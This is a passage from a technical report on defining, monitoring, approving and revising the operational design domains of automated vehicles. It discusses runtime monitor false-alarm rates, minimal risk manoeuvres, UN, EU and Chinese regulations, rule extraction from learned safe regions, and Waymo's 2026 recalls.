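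Each monitor's threshold was set for a fixed false-alarm rate. The table shows the share of episodes that RiskMonitor-G detected, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53% (41–65%) | 69% (58–80%) | 84% (75–92%) |
| VAD | 34% (24–43%) | 46% (36–55%) | 71% (64–79%) |
| GenAD | 48% (38–58%) | 69% (59–78%) | 77% (68–85%) |
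| SparseDrive | 54% (43–65%) | 58% (48–69%) | 73% (64–83%) |

With a false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G missed about half of the episodes for three planners and two thirds for VAD. Its results for single moments look far better. Given a randomly chosen dangerous moment and a randomly chosen safe one, it gives the dangerous one the higher score about 90% of the time for every planner.

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates is 30 per hour, 300 times the rate in the invented motorway case. If domain exits occurred only once in 100 hours and the monitor caught half of them, about one alarm in 6,000 would be real. Xiong and colleagues note that 50 minutes of data is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour, and they don't claim that the monitor is ready for the road.

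The planners entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, but these episodes were not crashes, because the recorded car never followed their plans. A planner on the road would also keep revising its path. The scoring doesn't measure warning time either, since an alarm at the end of an episode still counts as a catch.

A much simpler monitor checks whether the planned path overlaps where the planner predicts other road users will be. RiskMonitor-G caught at least as many episodes as this monitor in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but its advantage was statistically significant in only four.

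Monitors that rely on a planner's signals can also miss what the planner misses. Between 11% and 21% of the dangerous moments involved an object that the planner hadn't detected. With its threshold set to flag 10% of safe moments, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's dangerous moments when UniAD had detected the object, but only 18% when it hadn't. The gap was much smaller for VAD and SparseDrive, so the problem depends partly on how the planner passes information between its parts.

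Xiong and colleagues also used the monitor to brake a simulated car controlled by UniAD. In 1,000 runs of dangerous scenarios, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. With stationary obstacles it fell from 36.6% to 0.6%, but with fast oncoming traffic it was still 55.6%. This is good evidence that the alarms can prevent collisions. The test did not measure availability, because it included no ordinary drives on which braking would have been needless.

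### When the response is dangerous

The best threshold for an alarm depends on what the vehicle does next. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $L$ the expected harm if the vehicle ignores a real exit, and $R$ the expected harm of the response itself. If the response prevents the harm from the exit, it is worthwhile only when

$$pL > R, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{R}{L}.$$

In the invented case, the monitor raises 109 alarms in 1,000 hours, nine of them real. If pulling onto the hard shoulder does 1% as much harm as an ignored exit, doing so at every alarm prevents the harm of nine ignored exits and adds the harm of about one. If the vehicle stops in a live motorway lane instead, and each stop does 20% as much harm as an ignored exit, the stops add the harm of about 22 ignored exits. That is more than the nine they prevent, so the vehicle would be safer without the monitor.

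Developers can therefore set a separate threshold for each response. A weak signal might be enough to justify slowing down, while stopping in a live lane should require much stronger evidence. The statistical methods described earlier can help keep an error rate below a limit, but someone still has to decide how harmful each kind of error is.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state the vehicle can reach at that moment, and may still be unsafe. They say a stop in a motorway lane usually isn't considered safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle can't minimise risk without first assessing its surroundings, which rules out simply braking wherever it is.

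Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different faults. According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether a condition is acceptable by how often the vehicle resorts to it, how dangerous the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. The speed of resolution also affects availability. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. If an operator has to examine every false alarm, five minutes per alarm could be too low an estimate.

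Moving a stopped vehicle has risks too. Kröger and Brettin give the examples of a remote operator losing the connection halfway through and a faulty vehicle swerving into the next lane. They question whether a vehicle should make a stop that would leave it in an unacceptable position the operator couldn't resolve. They suggest limiting the ODD to places where the vehicle can reach an acceptable stop. For the motorway feature, that could exclude a long stretch without a hard shoulder, even if the feature drives well there.

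Weather can also trigger alarms in many vehicles at once. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes how several driverless vehicles pulled over as a safety response during severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp area. An average of 0.1 alarms per hour per vehicle could mean scattered stops across a city or dozens in the same ten minutes. Developers need to record how alarms cluster, because the harm of one stop depends on how many other vehicles have stopped nearby.

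### Deciding whether an exit happened

To count missed exits, developers need an independent record of when the vehicle left its domain. For declared conditions, they can use reference instruments, weather records or people who review the recordings, rather than the monitor's own sensors. If the rain sensor reads 3 mm/h when the true figure is 6 mm/h, and the domain's limit lies between the two, the monitor misses the exit and its log doesn't show that one occurred.

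Scoring a monitor is harder when the boundary is an estimate. Suppose the motorway feature's declared domain ends at $v + 7r = 130$, but on real roads the feature starts to fail too often at 120. A monitor that raises an alarm exactly at 130 gets a perfect score against the declared domain, although it gives no warning between 120 and 130, where the feature already fails too often. A better monitor that raises an alarm at 120 is scored as raising a false alarm on every drive that enters this range without crossing 130.

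The landing experiment shows the opposite disagreement. Dario and colleagues' domain monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, so its rejections were correct by that definition. But the network had been right on 78% of the images the monitor rejected, and the scoring counted these as lost availability. They could mean that the domain is too narrow.

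Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact boundary of the domain in advance. They use a labelled data set instead and assume that it represents the domain well. That assumption is hard to check for an inferred domain, especially if the same data or rules helped define it. Salvi and colleagues, for instance, used one set of learned rules both to define the domain and to monitor the detector inside it.

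Developers can avoid much of this confusion by keeping two counts. One compares alarms with independently measured exits from the declared domain. The other compares alarms with failures, whether inside or outside that domain. In the example with the boundaries at 130 and 120, the first count would show that the monitor enforces the declared limit, and the second would show that the limit is wrong.

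Both counts should also record how serious each event was. A one-second exit at 131 km/h on a dry road is within the error of many measurements, but driving through a cloudburst at 100 km/h is a clear and dangerous exit. If the two count equally, a monitor can improve its catch rate by detecting trivial exits and still miss the dangerous ones.

### Error rates as safety indicators in service

Once vehicles are in service, developers can use the monitor's error rates to test whether the safety case still holds. A safety performance indicator is a measured value with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for automated lorries that drive between logistics hubs and aren't allowed to operate in heavy snowfall.

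Loba and colleagues' top claim is that a lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain. To support it, the developers must show that the lorry measures the relevant conditions correctly, recognises an exit and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The basic template left out the last step, which Loba and colleagues added for this example. The step can matter because manoeuvres sometimes fail. If a monitor catches 90% of exits and 95% of the resulting manoeuvres succeed, the vehicle handles only about 86% of exits safely.

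They propose two indicators. The first is the false-negative rate for snowfall detection, or the share of real snowfall that the system fails to recognise. The second is the share of triggered manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition. If either indicator crosses its threshold, the developers investigate the cause. They may find that the original threshold rested on a poor assumption, or that they need to improve the manoeuvre, change the sensors or restrict the ODD.

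A large fleet can provide enough data for such indicators fairly quickly. At one exit per 100 hours, 100 lorries each driving ten hours a day would have about ten exits a day. If the monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, expected missed exits would rise from about 30 to 60 a month. A single lorry would need more than eight years to collect as much data as the fleet does in that month.

The success rate of manoeuvres is easier to measure, because the lorry can record every manoeuvre it starts. The false-negative rate needs outside evidence, such as weather records or reports from other vehicles, because a lorry that fails to recognise snow doesn't log the failure. Developers need both indicators, because a lorry that recognises only the lightest snowfall could complete every stop it starts safely but never stop in heavy snow.

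## Turning a learned region into a domain a regulator can approve

Once developers have tested a safe region and built a monitor for it, they have to write it down as a declared domain, using conditions that officials can understand, the vehicle can measure on the road, and outside testers can reproduce. The domain's boundary should also stay the same through ordinary software updates, because every new boundary needs new tests and new documents.

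As explained earlier, a threshold on a network's confidence score can't serve as a declared limit, and retraining would also change what the score means. The motorway feature's limit, $v + 7r \le 130$, works much better, but the usual ways of writing an ODD suit a separate limit on each variable better than one that combines them.

### How the standards express conditions

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy and sets requirements for the format of an ODD. A statement can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. ASAM's OpenODD standard puts ODDs into files that software can process. Developers can write an ODD as tables, in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in ASAM's scenario language, and convert between these forms.

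The OpenODD concept paper describes what different users need from such a file. Regulators need to read and exchange it, road operators want version control, and analysts comparing two versions of an ODD need to know which scenarios the change added or removed. ASAM also requires a binary boundary, so every attribute in the chosen taxonomy needs values that are clearly inside or outside the ODD. A fuzzy score therefore needs a cut-off before it can go into the file.

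The taxonomy can never be complete, so developers who find a weakness in an unlisted condition, such as low sun, have to extend the taxonomy first.

A sloping or curved boundary is awkward because it combines several attributes in one formula. ASAM's concept paper proposes optional extensions that call functions written in languages such as Python or C. A developer could use one to calculate $v + 7r$, which anyone can check by hand. A developer could even use one to run a neural network, but then the official would see the name of a program instead of a condition.

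### From a triangle to a few rules

Suppose the motorway feature's limit already includes a margin for simulation error, and the developers want to replace that limit with rules of the form "rain at most $a$, speed at most $b$". The safe region is a triangle, and each rule covers a rectangle inside it. The rules can overlap, and the vehicle may drive if it satisfies any of them. Together they make up a single ODD, since in ASAM's terminology a feature has only one.

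| Number of rules | Limits that keep the most area | Share of the triangle kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 mm/h and 95 km/h | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3.3 mm/h and 106.7 km/h; 6.7 mm/h and 83.3 km/h | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2.5 mm/h and 112.5 km/h; 5 mm/h and 95 km/h; 7.5 mm/h and 77.5 km/h | 3/4 |

With $n$ rules, the best arrangement leaves $n+1$ small triangles uncovered along the sloping line. Each is $1/(n+1)$ as wide and as tall as the original, so the lost share is

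$$(n+1) \times \frac{1}{(n+1)^2} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Keeping 90% of the area therefore takes nine rules, and keeping 99% takes 99. Few officials would want to read 99 rules for two attributes when a single inequality describes the whole region.

The loss from a single rule grows quickly with the number of conditions. If $d$ conditions trade off against each other along a flat boundary in the same way, the largest box covers $d!/d^d$ of the region, which is 22% for three conditions and 9% for four. Developers with several interacting conditions have a strong reason to ask whether the regulator will accept a formula, or a table that gives the top speed for each level of rain.

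### Why the rules should lie inside the region

A program that extracts rules by minimising the total misclassified area would choose a different rectangle for the triangle, one that allows rain up to 6.7 mm/h and speeds up to 106.7 km/h. This rule keeps 78% of the safe region, compared with the inner rule's 50%, but an eighth of the area it permits is unsafe, in the corner with the fastest driving and heaviest rain. An ordinary accuracy score treats forbidding a safe trip and permitting an unsafe one as equally bad, so developers have to rule out the second kind of error explicitly.

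Even a rule that only touches the line is hard to confirm. If the failure rate never falls as rain or speed increases, tests at a rectangle's outer corner cover the entire rule, as explained earlier. This is an advantage of rectangles, because a sloping line has no single worst point. But at a corner on the line, the failure rate is about 1%, which is the limit. With two rules and a total error chance of 5%, each corner needs 368 tests without a failure, and the feature would pass them only 2.5% of the time. If the developers move the corner back to a point where the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of passing them rises to 69%.

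Setting the limits back from the boundary also makes the domain more stable. Limits of 5 mm/h and 90 km/h cover 43% of the triangle instead of 50%, but they stay inside the safe region if retraining moves the boundary from 130 to 125. The developers can then keep the same declared limits once new tests have confirmed them.

The confirming tests have to come after the learned region is translated into rules, because a result that holds on average over the whole triangle may not hold in a smaller rectangle.

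### Why area is a poor measure

The best two rules by area can miss most of the safe driving hours. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 hours were inside the best single rectangle, 60 were dry and faster than 95 km/h, and 10 were beyond the line. If the 60 dry hours were all at 110 to 120 km/h, the two rules would cover at most 30 of the 90 safe hours, because they stop at 106.7 km/h.

A better pair combines the original rectangle with a rule for dry roads. If "dry" means less than 0.2 mm/h of rain, the second rule can allow speeds up to 128 km/h. Together, the rules cover only 52% of the triangle but serve all 90 hours. The dry rule covers a very thin strip, so a program that maximises area would probably never select it.

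The two rules create a sudden drop in the speed limit, which neither area nor hours measures. When rain passes 0.2 mm/h, the top speed falls from 128 to 95 km/h. A vehicle at the old limit needs about nine seconds to slow down at one metre per second squared, and during that time it is outside its declared domain. The sloping line would have lowered the limit gradually. A third rule, allowing 112 km/h in rain up to 2.5 mm/h, would add no hours in this example but would halve the sudden drop.

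### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted two documents. One, UN Regulation No. 185, sets common provisions for approving vehicles with an ADS, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through national law. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that can't do so must give the forum its reasons in writing.

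The manufacturer has to describe the ODD, but how much detail it must give still depends partly on guidance. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that negotiators were still working on the scope of safety case documents at a workshop in Shanghai in February 2026. The draft guidance on the safety case includes a sentence on dependencies between ODD parameters. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal from WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, to make that sentence refer to attributes *and their values*. That wording would suit the motorway feature, whose permitted speed depends on how heavy the rain is. It also suggests that the drafters don't expect every limit to be independent of the others.

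The guidance adds no obligations and isn't final. A UN working party has sent a revised draft to the forum, which could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

The safety case must show that the manufacturer has identified the hazards, reduced them and validated the system for its intended scope. UN News reports that the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must then monitor the vehicles in service. According to Sidley, the draft requires them to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use them to update the hazard analysis.

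One reportable occurrence, failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when one is necessary, bears directly on domain exits. SAE International pointed out in an April 2026 proposal on the guidance, which is among UNECE's documents, that the rules don't require a report if the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. A vehicle that leaves its domain in a cloudburst and stops in a live motorway lane would therefore not have to be reported under this item. A developer who wants to know whether exits are safe would still have to record such stops.

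### The EU regulation in more detail

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in automated parking. It can cover a driverless lorry that uses a motorway between two depots, but not a car on the same motorway that hands control back to its driver while moving.

The manufacturer sets the ODD's conditions and boundaries. The system has to recognise conditions including rain, snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings and road type. It must anticipate leaving the ODD and, on reaching a boundary, manoeuvre into a minimal risk condition. The approval tests also check that the vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping in its lane too often. A vehicle whose learned region is full of small gaps could fail that check even if every limit in the region were correct.

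The authority chooses its own combinations of speed, road curvature and other parameters rather than just repeating the manufacturer's tests, and it can add scenarios from anywhere in the ODD. If nobody has tested a condition that can occur inside the ODD, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle handles it safely. In a region fitted by a surrogate model, these untested conditions include every point the model interpolated between tests.

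For EU approvals, the regulation also settles the earlier question of whether to limit the average or each condition. The manufacturer has to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Good results on dry roads can't offset bad ones in rain, at least where rain defines a separate scenario.

Some requirements allow no failures. For example, the system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. This is a problem for a domain inferred from a statistical limit. If the authority runs 20 independent tests at a point where the true failure rate is 1%, there is an 18% chance of at least one failure. The developer might regard that failure as one of the permitted 1%, but the authority would have seen the vehicle break a rule. Developers who infer a domain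 for EU approval therefore need a much stricter limit than the hypothetical 1%, or a definition of failure that includes a safety margin before a collision.

In service, the vehicle must record events such as collisions, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the moment it reaches a minimal risk condition, each with the time, position and software version. Leaving the ODD is not listed as a separate event. If the vehicle recognises an exit, the record will usually show the manoeuvre that the exit triggers, but an exit it misses will have no entry of its own.

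*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a later guide from the Commission's research centre, has an addendum on approval tests and the ODD.

### China, and whether anyone bars an inferred domain

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person who should take over from a Level 3 system doesn't, the vehicle must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do it. A separate standard, GB/T 45312-2025, covers the conditions under which an ADS is designed to operate. The T means it is only recommended, so it can't prohibit a domain by itself, though a binding rule could refer to it. A manufacturer would have to check the mandatory standard for any rule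 on how to derive the domain's limits.

The EU regulation prescribes no method for choosing an ODD's boundaries, so a manufacturer may infer them. It would still have to disclose much of its method, because the application includes the validation approach, scenario selection, tools and results, along with the results' uncertainty and interpretation. The authority also checks that the manufacturer followed its declared development process. No item explicitly requires the manufacturer to explain how it arrived at the ODD, which seems a mistake. An authority that receives "rain up to 5 mm/h" can't tell whether an engineer chose the number in advance or a program chose it after 10,000 tests, and the second case risks selection bias.

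The UN rules also leave it to the manufacturer to describe the ODD, and neither Sidley's account nor UN News mentions any restriction on how the manufacturer arrives at it. Since the safety case has to justify the intended scope, an assessor could reasonably ask the manufacturer to explain there how it derived the ODD.

### What a submission would contain

A submission for an inferred domain should let an assessor reproduce the written limits from the test results. The motorway feature's developers might file the following, again with invented figures.

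| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Declared limits | 60 to 120 km/h in rain below 0.2 mm/h; 60 to 90 km/h in rain from 0.2 to 5 mm/h; no low sun |
| Method | Surrogate fitted to simulated results; boundary lowered after paired road tests; two rules placed inside it |
| Data | All exploratory runs, including failures and discarded runs, with the share of driving in each condition |
| Software version | Identifiers for the driving system, the runtime monitor and the simulator |
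| Uncertainty | Interval for the boundary, error of the rain sensor, and conditions with few tests |
| Confirming tests | 368 newly drawn scenarios at the outer corner of each rule, with the plan fixed in advance |
| Excluded regions | A map of what the limits leave out, with the reason for each exclusion |

The submission should list every region that failed confirmation, as well as the 736 confirming tests. An assessor who sees only the confirming tests can't tell how many domains the developers tried before this one.

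Each excluded region needs a stated reason because the reasons have different consequences. The developers exclude low sun because the feature fails in it too often, and speeds below 60 km/h because nobody tested them. Driving at 60 km/h in 8 mm/h of rain is well within the learned boundary, since $60 + 56 = 116$, and is excluded only because the declared limits are two simple rules. In a cloudburst, the feature can slow down through this third region while it arranges a handover or a stop, because the developers have evidence that it still drives reliably there.

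The limit the vehicle enforces must allow for the rain sensor's error. If the sensor can read up to 1 mm/h too low, the monitor has to act at a reading of 4 mm/h to keep the true rain at or below 5 mm/h. The regulator should see both the 4 mm/h threshold and the 5 mm/h limit. Otherwise, a tester with an accurate rain gauge will see the feature switch off early and report a fault.

The software version identifies which system the evidence applies to. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must report changes to the sensors or their installation for further assessment. It must keep the documents available for at least ten years after production ends. It may keep the detailed safety analysis at its own offices if the authority can inspect it there. An inferred domain depends heavily on this confidential material, so an assessor would need enough time and skill to examine the fitting method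 as well as the final rules.

### Approval as a continuing experiment

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues that documents and tests can't settle the matter before the vehicles are on the road. Eriksson starts from the premise that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an ADS will behave in real conditions, because some of its behaviour emerges only when it interacts with open, physical surroundings.

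According to Eriksson, the EU regulation responds in three ways. It uses ODDs to limit where the systems drive, assesses the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of the workings of its parts, and shifts much of the checking to road tests and surveillance after sale. The last change removes the line between testing and deployment. Eriksson sees the result as a real-world experiment on the public, in which the approval process never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after approval.

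The regulation's text gives this argument some support. A manufacturer that departs from the listed scenario parameters has to back up its own assumptions with data from vehicles in service, which can only exist after approval. The rules are also changing in the way Eriksson describes. The EU amended its regulation in March 2026, and the UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments to its new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

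The word "experiment" may still be too strong. Before approval, the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the authority has to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Regulators also monitor ordinary cars after sale and recall them for faults that appear in use. But the criticism is stronger for an inferred domain, because its boundary is openly an estimate. The developers of the motorway feature expect it to fail rarely at 90 km/h in 5 mm/h of rain, and other people will be exposed to the risk when that expectation is tested in the first wet winter.

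If approval is partly an experiment, there is a good case for running it in stages. Since 2022, a special EU scheme has let manufacturers register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible for one use only, automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It also requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. If a positioning error briefly makes a vehicle appear to have left its car park, the vehicle may continue once it has confirmed its location.

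A first stage of this size could test within a year how the vehicles handle domain exits, but not whether they meet a target for deaths. If 1,500 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, they drive about 5.5 million hours in a year. At one domain exit per 100 hours, that gives about 55,000 exits, more than enough to check whether the monitor recognises them and how the vehicles stop. The EU regulation suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for this fleet.

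Staged approval therefore can't prove that the vehicles are safe enough before most of them are on the road. It can limit how many people an error affects, and it works best if the authority decides in advance which results would stop the next stage, such as the system catching fewer than 90% of exits from the domain. An inferred domain suits staged approval because it comes with numerical predictions for stated conditions. The people who share the road with the first 1,500 vehicles still have no say in whether they take part.

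## Widening and narrowing the domain after deployment

A regulator approves a domain on the evidence available at the time, but the developers keep updating the software and the vehicles keep adding evidence. The developers have to check which limits still hold after each update, and decide when the evidence justifies widening or narrowing the domain.

### Why a domain belongs to one software version

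An inferred domain describes where one version of a model performed well. Retraining can change the whole network, so images added to improve driving at night can alter how it handles rain. Suppose the motorway feature does 95% of its driving in dry weather and 5% in rain. Retraining cuts its failure rate in dry weather from 0.5% to 0.2% but raises it in rain from 0.8% to 3%. The average failure rate falls from about 0.52% to 0.34%, but the new version no longer meets the 1% limit in rain.

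US recall reports already link defects to software releases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo driving systems with software older than the 7 November 2024 release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns vehicles that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended. That defect affected software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. The start date suggests that an update introduced the defect, but it doesn't prove that earlier versions handled buses correctly.

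The corrected software is a new version that needs testing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Developers can keep evidence about the world after an update, but they have to renew evidence about the model.

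| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| How often each condition occurs | Keep |
| Scenarios and sensor recordings | Keep if the sensors are the same, and run the new version on them |
| Passes, failures and the performance boundary | Renew |
| Safety margin for simulation error | Renew, because the new network may react differently to simulated images |
| Confidence thresholds and learned monitors | Recalibrate and retest |

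Test results from before an update reduce the testing needed afterwards only if the update can't affect the operating condition being tested. For example, a new parking network that never runs on motorways leaves the motorway evidence valid. Otherwise, showing that the update broke very little takes more scenarios than testing the new version directly. If the old version fails in at most 0.5% of scenarios and the update breaks at most another 0.5%, the new version fails in at most 1%. But supporting the limit on new failures with 95% confidence takes 598 scenarios with no new failure, while 299 failure-free scenarios would support the 1% limit directly.

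Rerunning old scenarios is still a good way to find what an update broke, as long as developers compare the results scenario by scenario. If the old and new versions each fail 10 of 1,000 scenarios, they may fail the same 10, or the update may have fixed those 10 and broken 10 others.

### Learning from human feedback how much to do alone

Salvi and colleagues' method, described earlier, lets developers update an ODD after release. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system that adjusts its own level of autonomy in each situation, based on feedback from people. The main example has four levels. At the lowest, a person does the task. At the second, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest it acts unsupervised.

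The system uses approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how people will respond in each situation. It then picks the level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty, including the penalty for human help. Suppose the penalty is 2 units for requesting approval, 1 for supervision and another 10 for each override. If people override the system 5% of the time, supervised driving has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 for asking. At an override rate of 20%, the expected penalty rises to 3 units, so the system should ask first.

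Basich and colleagues define the system's competence for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as the cheapest level, given perfect knowledge of how people respond:

$$\text{competence}(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\, q(s,a,l).$$

Here $q$ is the expected cost of taking the action at level $l$ and continuing to the goal. Unlike the failure rate that defines a competence region, this describes the system and its supervisors together. A supervisor lowers a good system's competence by distrusting it, and can raise a bad system's competence by trusting it too much.

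The system can't extend its own permissions. Under a rule called gated exploration, it needs a person's approval before trying a level it isn't yet permitted to use.

Basich and colleagues prove that, as feedback accumulates, the system converges on the most efficient level in every situation, whatever its initial model of people's responses. They call such a system level-optimal. The proof assumes that every combination of situation and action keeps recurring, that people's responses are consistent and eventually stable, and that people would permit every step from the starting level to the most efficient one.

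Driving could easily break the first two assumptions. People's responses settle only if the system's abilities stay fixed, so feedback on the old version may be wrong for the new one. A vehicle that never enters heavy rain also gets no feedback about it, so the theorem guarantees nothing for heavy rain. Even when the assumptions hold, the proof doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

In the simulated driving test, an obstacle blocked a single-lane road and the vehicle had to pass it through the oncoming lane. At first, the vehicle needed approval before it edged out. Once in the oncoming lane, it could no longer safely stop and wait for an answer, so a person supervised and could take over. Over ten trials, the system became level-optimal in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 feedback signals, most of them in the first 20 attempts.

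The system then stopped improving because it had learned to pass the obstacle without supervision, so it received no more feedback, and it had rarely or never visited the remaining 10% of situations. The 90% measures how often the system chose the right level of supervision, not how often it passed safely. Sixty signals would also be far too few to support a 1% failure limit. Even 60 approvals in a row for the same manoeuvre would show, with 95% confidence, only that people refuse it less than 5% of the time.

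Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) point out in a follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, that a system can converge and still have low competence because its model may lack a condition that people consider. They use apparently random feedback as a sign of such a gap. For example, people might approve half of a robot's requests to open a door and refuse the rest. Once the robot takes the door's size into account, it may find that they approve every light door and refuse every heavy one. Similarly, a supervisor's takeovers from the motorway feature in low sun would look random if the system recorded only rain and speed. Inconsistent overrides could therefore help developers find a missing attribute.

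### Conditions the vehicle never meets

The same lack of feedback affects any domain that developers revise from road data. Failures eventually show developers which conditions they wrongly included, but the vehicle collects no evidence that it could have handled the ones they wrongly excluded, because it never drives in them.

Over time, this bias shrinks the domain. Suppose the motorway feature's developers review 100 encounters in each cell of rain and speed every month and remove any cell with two or more failures. A cell with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, has a 9% chance of removal each month and a 68% chance within a year, and once it is removed, ordinary driving can never restore it.

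Developers can get the missing evidence through supervised driving, in which the feature operates in heavy rain with a trained driver at the wheel. The feature's decisions then have real consequences, but the driver's interventions hide some of the outcomes. If the driver intervenes 12 times in 1,000 encounters and nothing else goes wrong, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.2%, which could put it above or below the limit. The developers would have to simulate what would have happened without each intervention.

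In shadow operation, a person drives while the feature computes what it would have done, without controlling the car. This is safer and can use cars that people already drive in heavy rain. It tests perception well, because a network's failure to detect a lorry shows up whoever is driving. It tests planning less well, because the feature's decisions never affect what happens next. Xiong and colleagues' tests on recorded scenes had the same weakness.

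In a staged release, a few vehicles operate slightly beyond the old limit without a supervisor. This is the only one of these methods that tests the service as passengers would use it, but it exposes the public to any mistake. Suppose the developers raise the rain limit from 5 to 6 mm/h for 100 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day. If rain in that range falls 0.5% of the time, the vehicles drive in it for a combined five hours a day on average. At six relevant encounters an hour, they would have about 300 in ten days. But those encounters might all come from one or two storms, so the developers would probably need a whole winter to learn how well the feature works in different kinds of rain.

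A cautious developer would start with shadow operation, then use supervised driving, and release vehicles in stages only if neither revealed a problem.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo had to change its operating limits several times in 2026. Its filings don't explain how it originally chose them, so the case is evidence about enforcing and revising a domain, not about inferring one.

Four of Waymo's recalls that year are relevant to the question. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flood recall, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the June recall. Claims Journal and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) provide the details of the two November recalls. Waymo owns the vehicles and can update them itself, so these recalls changed software or operating limits and required no visit to a dealer.

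| Filed | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | On faster roads, may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | 3,791 | Weather and map restrictions from 20 April, with a final remedy still in development |
| 17 June | May enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed | 3,871 | New software from 16 June, with freeway driving resuming from 25 June |
| 19 November | May enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
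| 19 November | May respond wrongly to police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update completed on 6 November |

The June recall followed six events in Phoenix in April, when vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more vehicles entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. According to NHTSA's report, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector would address only the first problem.

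The flood recall is a clearer case of a system that recognised a danger and responded badly. On 20 April, an empty vehicle on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. It would have passed a test that counted only detections.

The police recall came after a collision. A vehicle had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A monitor that judges each image separately could miss a condition that still applies when the vehicle can no longer see it.

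Waymo's restrictions were much broader than the weaknesses that led to them. It stopped driving on freeways altogether, although the problem was closed lanes. A vehicle that can't reliably recognise a closed lane also can't obey a rule to stay out of one, so the limit has to be based on something it can recognise, such as the type of road. Similarly, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places where floods on faster roads were more likely, rather than simply telling its vehicles to avoid floods.

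NHTSA treated the flood restrictions as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy. A written ODD can exclude a condition permanently, but in this recall the exclusion gave the company time to fix the vehicle.

### The return to freeways and California's restriction

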